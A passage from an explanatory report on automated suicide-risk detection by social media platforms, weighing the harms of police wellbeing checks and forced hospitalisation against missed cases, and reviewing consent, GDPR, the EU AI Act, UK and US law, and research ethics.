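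Graded responses also need services at every level. *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage* reports that primary care clinicians were uneasy about rating young people at moderate risk because suitable care was scarce or slow, and many saw a need to move these patients to low or high risk. If a platform has no counsellors and no clinicians who can respond the same day, it will in practice have only two responses instead of four, a link to a helpline or a visit from the police.

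### The harm from doing too much

A police visit can end in violence. *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police* (Ward, Fix and colleagues, 2025) used public records and news reports to identify 2,454 people whom US police shot between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving mental health symptoms or substance use. Two thirds of them died. Police were responding to a suicidal or behavioural crisis in 563 cases and carrying out a wellbeing check in 91, or about 109 cases a year in total. Most of the 2,454 had threatened others, but 10% had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour. A clinician or other civilian responder was present in 1% of cases.

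Police use less-lethal force far more often than deadly force. San Diego police killed eight people in crisis between 2016 and 2022 and used less-lethal force on more than 1,500 after mental health calls, according to MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025).

These counts don't give the risk per visit because they leave out visits that ended peacefully. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that wellbeing checks were 74% more likely to be associated with a fatal injury than police responses to gunfire. That comparison appears to cover only people police shot, so it doesn't mean that wellbeing checks are more dangerous. The risk per visit is probably small, but a company that requests thousands of checks a year, as Facebook may have done in 2018, exposes many people to it, including some who were never in danger.

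Involuntary hospital care can also do harm. A Liberty Street Economics study in Allegheny County used the near-random assignment of physicians to compare similar people who were and weren't hospitalised. The results apply to people for whom physicians would disagree about whether to hospitalise, about 43% of those evaluated. Among them, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It also raised the risk of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from 3.3%. Earnings fell and more people used homeless shelters for the first time, while use of medication and outpatient care did not clearly improve.

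These findings come from one county and don't apply to people whom nearly every physician would admit. They are still a strong warning for platforms, because physicians would probably disagree about whether to admit someone whom responders bring to hospital because of an ambiguous post.

Fear of such responses can silence people who have never experienced one. About two in five American adults worry that contacting 988 could bring the police or lead to a forced hospital stay, according to a national survey cited by Aubel and colleagues. NHS England warns that fear of hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings. If Mara saw police arrive at another user's home after a post like hers, she might stop posting. She would then no longer get replies from strangers, and the system would have no new posts from which to detect a later crisis.

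### The harm from doing too little

A weak response can leave someone in danger without help. In the Allegheny County baseline, roughly one in 90 people in crisis died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalisation made matters worse in the disputed cases, but those people still needed better help than they got.

A low rating can also lead clinicians to stop paying attention to a patient. *Suicide risk assessment* warns that clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide once they have classified a patient as low-risk, and that some patients get no evidence-based treatment or hardly any follow-up after leaving hospital. A high rating can do harm too, because clinicians may postpone trauma treatment or restrict the patient's movements, although about 95% of people rated high-risk will never die by suicide.

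When the reviewer is unsure and there is time, it is better to start with a response that staff can strengthen later, because nobody can undo a police visit. For example, a counsellor can send a message first and call if there is no reply.

### Follow-up and the record

A reply from Mara would be better evidence about her state than any of her posts, but it would not be conclusive. NHS England advises practitioners not to take a denial of suicidal thoughts at face value. If she thanks the counsellor and says she is fine, a second message the next day is still reasonable. If she then asks for no more contact and shows no sign of immediate danger, staff should stop contacting her.

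The record should include the score, the reviewer's independent judgement, the response, the time each step took, what the person reported and any complaint or injury. Cases without a reply need their own category. Suppose staff contact 100 people, 40 reply and 30 of those confirm suicidal thoughts. The PPV is 75% among those who replied, but could be anything from 30% to 90% among all 100, depending on how many of the other 60 had suicidal thoughts.

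Developers will want to retrain the model on records of reviewers' decisions. If they treat every dismissed flag as a false alarm, the model will learn the reviewers' mistakes too. A second reviewer should therefore check a sample of dismissed cases before the model is retrained.

### Tests before and after launch

In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li and colleagues call human review, clear escalation rules and prospective clinical validation mandatory before any real-world use. A platform can begin with silent running, in which the system scores live posts but nobody outside the test sees the results. This shows how many flags ordinary posts produce, and how many of them seem justified once reviewers have read a sample. Reviewers will also come across people in immediate danger, so the platform has to commit beforehand to treating these cases like reports from users.

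A prospective trial can then test whether the response helps. The platform could randomly assign flagged users to the new response or its usual one, and later ask both groups about their suicidal thoughts, use of care and any harm. A trial would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.4 percentage points, the more cautious estimate from the Koko trial. The platform could test the whole system, including the effect of knowing that software reads every post, by introducing it region by region in random order.

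#### Estimating missed cases

Regular audits of unflagged accounts are the only direct check on sensitivity, and they require a lot of reading. In the earlier example, the lower cut-off produced 800 correct flags. If auditors then read 1,000 random unflagged accounts and found three people at risk, the 95% interval for the number missed would run from about 50 to 690, which would put sensitivity between 54% and 94%. If they read 10,000 accounts and found 26, the range for sensitivity would narrow to between 73% and 86%, but the reading would take one reviewer 200 working days at 50 accounts a day.

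Auditors could find more missed cases by concentrating on users who score just below the cut-off, but they would learn little about people whose posts look ordinary. To estimate how many of these people are suicidal, the platform would have to invite a random sample of users, flagged and unflagged, to answer a questionnaire.

#### Drift and switching off

After launch, staff should track the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirm and the delay before someone responds, separately for each language and main user group. A sudden change could come from the news, new slang, a new model version or tired reviewers. To narrow down the cause, staff can rescore a fixed set of old posts. If the scores change, the software has changed; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the users or the reviewers.

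The platform should set the conditions for switching the system off before launch, when it has less to lose by being strict. Suppose it adopts Cerebral's ratio of 20 to 1, so that the system does more harm than good if its PPV is below 4.8%. With the higher cut-off in the earlier example, PPV is 8.3%, so reviewers can expect to confirm about 42 of every 500 flags. Chance alone would rarely reduce that number below 30, and fewer than 24 would put the sample's PPV below the 4.8% limit.

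Other conditions for a shutdown should include a backlog that makes same-day contact impossible, a much higher rate of missed cases in one group of users, and a death or serious injury during a visit that the system prompted. The platform may not need to shut everything down at once. It could stop requesting police visits while counsellors continue to send messages. Helpline links and the button for reporting a worrying post should keep working even when the model is off.

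## What do consent, privacy and the law require?

Even if a platform handles every flag carefully, it still faces the objection that Mara never asked anyone to assess her mental health. In her fifth post she tells strangers that she has been thinking about suicide, so a system that detects this reveals only what she chose to disclose. Her first three posts mention poor sleep, lost contact with friends and feeling like a burden. If a system infers suicidal thoughts from those, it creates health information that she has not disclosed and may not have recognised herself.

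The argument for allowing screening is that anyone can read a public post. A friend who read Mara's three posts might reach the same conclusion as the software, and most people would want the friend to act on it. But a friend knows Mara and can ask how she is, whereas a company's software assesses everyone and can store the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it elsewhere can violate those norms even if it was never secret. Critics of Samaritans Radar, an app that searched only public tweets, made a similar complaint.

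Nissenbaum's argument is convincing within its scope. By posting publicly, Mara accepts that strangers will read her words, but not that a company will keep an estimate of her suicide risk. Keeping that estimate would need a separate justification, most plausibly that it helps her. The evidence that it does is still weak, since García-Martínez and colleagues rated none of the 18 detection studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias.

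### Opt-in, opt-out or no choice

Under an opt-in system, the platform screens only people who have agreed. Researchers who recruit account holders already work this way, as Kaminsky and colleagues did when testing SAIPH. Users who opt in can also decide in advance whom the platform should contact and which responses they would accept. The main drawback is low coverage. In the earlier example, a system found 800 of the 1,000 people at risk among 100,000 users. If only 10% of users joined, it would find about 80. If people at risk were half as likely to join as everyone else, it would find about 40, and PPV would fall from 3.7% to 1.9%.

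An opt-out system screens everyone except those who refuse. It would find far more people at risk than an opt-in system, and anyone who fears a police visit could opt out. But screening by default is a poor substitute for consent if most users don't know the system exists. The platform would have to tell them clearly, and a notice in the terms of service would not be enough.

Facebook screened users without asking for their consent. Its software scanned nearly every post in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide-screening tool is used in the US*. The best argument for screening without consent is that someone in immediate danger may be unable to answer a request for it, and that those who most need help may be the least likely to sign up. However, an emergency justifies responding to a known danger. Finding emergencies requires a platform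 to scan everyone's posts, including those of the vast majority who are not in immediate danger.

Most evidence about what users accept concerns the response rather than the scanning. In the Weibo project by Liu and colleagues, most people who rated the unsolicited messages were at least neutral about them. Many American adults, however, fear that contacting a crisis line could bring the police. People may therefore accept a private message but reject a system that can send police to their home. A useful survey would ask about scanning, messages and police visits separately, and include people who have been suicidal.

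A reasonable compromise would be to screen people's posts by default only to offer them support, with clear notice and an easy way to opt out. Contacting relatives would require the person's prior agreement unless a reviewer saw signs of immediate danger.

### Health data that nobody disclosed

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, including mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data from which sensitive information can be deduced. In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else. An estimate that Mara has a 30% chance of suicidal ideation would therefore probably be health data, even if it is wrong.

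A company needs a general legal basis for using personal data and, for health data, one of a short list of exceptions. Four are relevant here:

- Explicit consent. This would permit an opt-in system.
- Data that the person has clearly made public. This might cover the words of Mara's fifth post, but posts visible only to friends don't qualify, and a new inference from public posts may not either. In another 2024 case, the Court held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation for advertising.
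- Vital interests. This covers saving a life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It could justify giving an ambulance service someone's location, but hardly a scan of every user.
- Public interest. This can apply without consent, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards.

The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline number probably doesn't have such effects, but sending the police without human review almost certainly does. When such a decision relies on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2023 the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same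 reasoning, a reviewer who approves nearly every flag may not count as real human involvement.

### Why Facebook held back in the European Union

When Facebook extended its detector to other countries in 2017, it left out the EU. VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* overstated the legal obstacle when it reported that privacy rules would require express consent from each of the company's 250 million users there. Consent is only one of the exceptions those rules allow, and Facebook later tried to rely on another.

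In early 2019 Facebook told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, it wanted to expand the system. The software would monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram, and the company would pass details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations. In its annual report for 2020, the Data Protection Commission (2021) describes concerns about the legal basis and about safeguards for sensitive data. Facebook argued that the public interest exception applied. The regulator suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities across Europe, and the company agreed.

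The regulator never formally banned the plan. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, told The Journal (*'Needed further thinking'*, 2021) that it was a "project that needed further thinking and analysis" and that Facebook had accepted that view. The pandemic then slowed the consultation because health authorities had more urgent work.

In late 2020 Facebook proposed a narrower use, and the regulator had no significant concerns as long as the only purpose was content moderation. According to Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, the software could reduce the visibility of posts that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, and delete them if its confidence was very high. It could not send them to staff who might offer the writer help.

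Perversely, if Mara had lived in France and the software had mistaken her fifth post for a breach of the rules, it could have hidden the post from people who might have replied, and no reviewer would have learned that she was in distress. Some commentators blamed privacy law for this kind of harm, as in Techdirt's *Unintended Consequences Of EU's New Internet Privacy Rules* (2018). Mosseri gives one indication of how large the harm might be. In the United States, the software had detected more than 80% of the accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. But without data on what happened to those people, we can't tell how many Europeans would have benefited. The regulator's request for outside health advice was reasonable, since Facebook had published no error rates.

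In April 2022 Meta began sending flagged posts from the United Kingdom to its reviewers, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator. Mosseri confirmed in the same update that the EU was still excluded. Meta now says it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries", but doesn't list them.

The UK had kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so the text of those rules can't fully explain the different outcome. British law also has a specific condition for protecting children and adults at risk, which can apply without consent. This condition may have helped, although Mosseri doesn't name the legal basis.

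### Duties on platforms and AI systems in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act pushes large platforms to address suicide risk. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being and to children. The European Commission can use these assessments as evidence. In April 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, in an investigation that drew on the platforms' own risk reports (European Commission, 2026).

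None of this requires platforms to screen users for suicidal thoughts. The Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post. A platform could reduce the risk in other ways, for example by recommending less content about self-harm or making it easier to report a worrying post.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of system (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

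One of the listed uses is sorting emergency calls or deciding where emergency services go first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples but do not mention suicide detection on social media. The table applies the draft to several possible designs.

| What the software does | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Hides or removes text posts that break platform rules | Not high-risk |
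| Finds worrying posts so that counsellors can offer support | Probably not high-risk, if it plays no part in sending emergency services |
| Recommends when or where to send emergency services | High-risk |
| Sorts chats with an emergency mental health service by urgency | High-risk |
| Infers distress from a person's face or voice in live video | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
| Diagnoses or predicts a mental illness | Possibly a medical device, and high-risk if it needs an outside assessment |

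It is hard to classify Meta's system as high-risk or not. The system alerts staff, who can then ask emergency services for a wellness check. Under the draft, software that detects an emergency before anyone calls is high-risk only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send responders. Meta could argue that its software only finds posts for review, but that argument would be weaker if the software also marked particular cases as needing a visit.

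Human review would not change a system's classification, because the European Commission bases it on the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and estimating a user's suicide risk from their posts almost certainly counts as profiling. The new duties generally don't apply to systems already in use before the deadline unless their design changes significantly, so older detectors could face less scrutiny than newer ones.

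### The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from content that encourages suicide or self-harm or gives instructions for either. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

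These duties protect people who see a post. Mara's fifth post doesn't encourage suicide, and the Act doesn't require a platform to find out whether she is safe. To avoid a fine, a platform might still remove posts like hers, which would cut her off from replies. Regulators could discourage this by checking how often platforms wrongly remove posts from people seeking help.

### The United States: privacy, devices and chatbots

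HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, would normally protect a doctor's record of Mara saying she was thinking about suicide, but it wouldn't protect the same words posted on Instagram. It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle data on their behalf, not a social media platform that screens its own users. Another federal law lets a platform give authorities a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to look for such emergencies.

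Some states fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data. Companies generally need consent to collect such information unless they need it to provide a service the person requested. The Act excludes information that people have lawfully made public, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers inferences from public posts.

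#### When software becomes a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition, with some exceptions. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid making medical claims for a detector. Card quotes Dan Muriello, one of the engineers behind Facebook's system, as saying that the team was not trying to make a mental health diagnosis. In 2021 Facebook added a notice that its algorithms were not meant to diagnose or treat any condition.

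Such a notice helps a company argue that its product isn't a medical device, but regulators can also consider how the company promotes and uses the product. The same model would be much more likely to count as a device if a company sold it to hospitals to identify suicidal patients. As a result, a tool that helps a trained clinician assess one patient may need regulatory review, while one that scans millions of people may not.

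#### California's SB 243

Newer state laws on suicidal ideation mostly concern chatbots. Krishnan and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by OpenAI that more than 1.2 million users a week had chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It doesn't cover posts in a social feed, though it could cover a chatbot that a social network offers. Operators must:

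- have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details
- refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- report each year from July 2027 how many referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, without any personal information about users
- use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation"

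People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law doesn't define "evidence-based", set a minimum sensitivity or require testing against clinical interviews. The "evidence-based" requirement also appears in the section on annual reports, so a company might argue that it applies only to the reported figures. The law requires the same referral whether someone has a passing thought or a firm plan. It therefore doesn't require companies to distinguish passive distress from active planning, although Krishnan and colleagues suggest that laws like this one are turning that distinction into a legal requirement.

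The annual reports, like Facebook's counts of wellness checks, will not show how accurately companies identify people at risk. A company could report a million referrals because it detects most of the people who are at risk or because it refers almost everyone who mentions death. California would need error rates from a sample of conversations to distinguish the two.

Collecting that evidence reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to comply. SB 243 keeps personal details out of the public reports but sets no limit on how long companies can store the conversations. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation and referring users to crisis services.

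### Research on people who never agreed to take part

University ethics boards in the United States often treat public posts as outside the rules on human subjects. A board at MIT exempted the study by Krishnan and colleagues because the posts were public and the researchers removed identifying details and did not contact the writers. In Europe, a public post is still personal data, so researchers also need a legal basis and safeguards.

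Removing usernames gives little protection if the text remains, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find its author. Krishnan and colleagues therefore release only Reddit's identification numbers for the posts and the psychiatrist's labels, and other researchers use the numbers to retrieve the text. Applicants for the data must be named researchers at an identifiable institution, and they must agree not to pass on the data, try to identify the writers or contact them. Researchers who want to publish an example can reword it and search for the new version to check that it doesn't lead back to the original.

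If researchers share only the numbers, a post also disappears from future copies when its author deletes it. Krishnan and colleagues accept this loss deliberately. It makes results harder to reproduce, because two teams may test their models on different posts, and people may be especially likely to delete the most revealing ones. But if a dataset shares the full text, someone who wrote in a crisis at 17 can never withdraw the post. The Kaggle dataset of r/SuicideWatch posts, which anyone can download in full, carries that risk. Researchers could partly solve the reproducibility problem by reporting how many posts were still available and rescoring earlier models on those.

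It is harder to decide what researchers owe someone who seems to be in danger now. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, a psychiatrist rated 212 recent posts at the highest level, which includes imminent attempts, and the team contacted none of the writers. Contact could have frightened people who had not agreed to take part, and it may have been too late to help by the time the posts were rated. Still, an ethics board should ask researchers for a plan before they collect recent posts. Researchers could, for example, use Reddit's own reporting system or work only with older posts. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's taskforce page, *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, identifies a need for ethical and safeguarding frameworks in research with suicidal people.

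### Keeping a risk score from being used against someone

A score that a platform creates to offer help could be valuable to organisations with other aims.

| Who might want the score | Possible harm | Existing limits |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Refusing life insurance or charging more for it | The AI Act treats pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. US health insurers mostly can't set prices by health, but life insurers often can. |
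| Employers | Rejecting an applicant or dismissing a worker | US disability law can protect people whom an employer wrongly believes to be ill, but they may never learn why they were rejected. |
| Police | Treating someone as dangerous long after a crisis | Emergency rules limit when a platform can disclose data, but not always how long police keep it. |
| Advertisers | Targeting people when they are most vulnerable | The Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiles that use health data. US protection varies by state. |

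Companies that collect mental health data sometimes share it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Cerebral, the telehealth company whose crisis detector worked well in live use, of sharing sensitive information about nearly 3.2 million people with companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million. The case wasn't about its crisis flags, but it shows that a company can intend to help patients and still mishandle their data.

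False alarms make misuse more harmful. At the low PPVs expected on a general platform, most people on a leaked list of flagged users would not be at risk. If the platform kept its flags permanently, each new scan would add more of these people to the list.

The simplest protection is to store less data. A platform could delete scores that don't lead to a flag immediately, and dismissed flags within weeks. It should store the remaining records separately from its advertising and recommendation systems, let only the response team open them and log each access. When it contacts emergency services, it should share what they need to find and help the person, such as a location and the worrying post, but not the score or the full posting history.

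Deleting records quickly makes it harder to find missed cases and investigate complaints. A platform can keep a small random sample for audits, with names removed and a fixed deletion date, and tell users about it. It should keep records of interventions longer, because people need to be able to find out why police came to their door.
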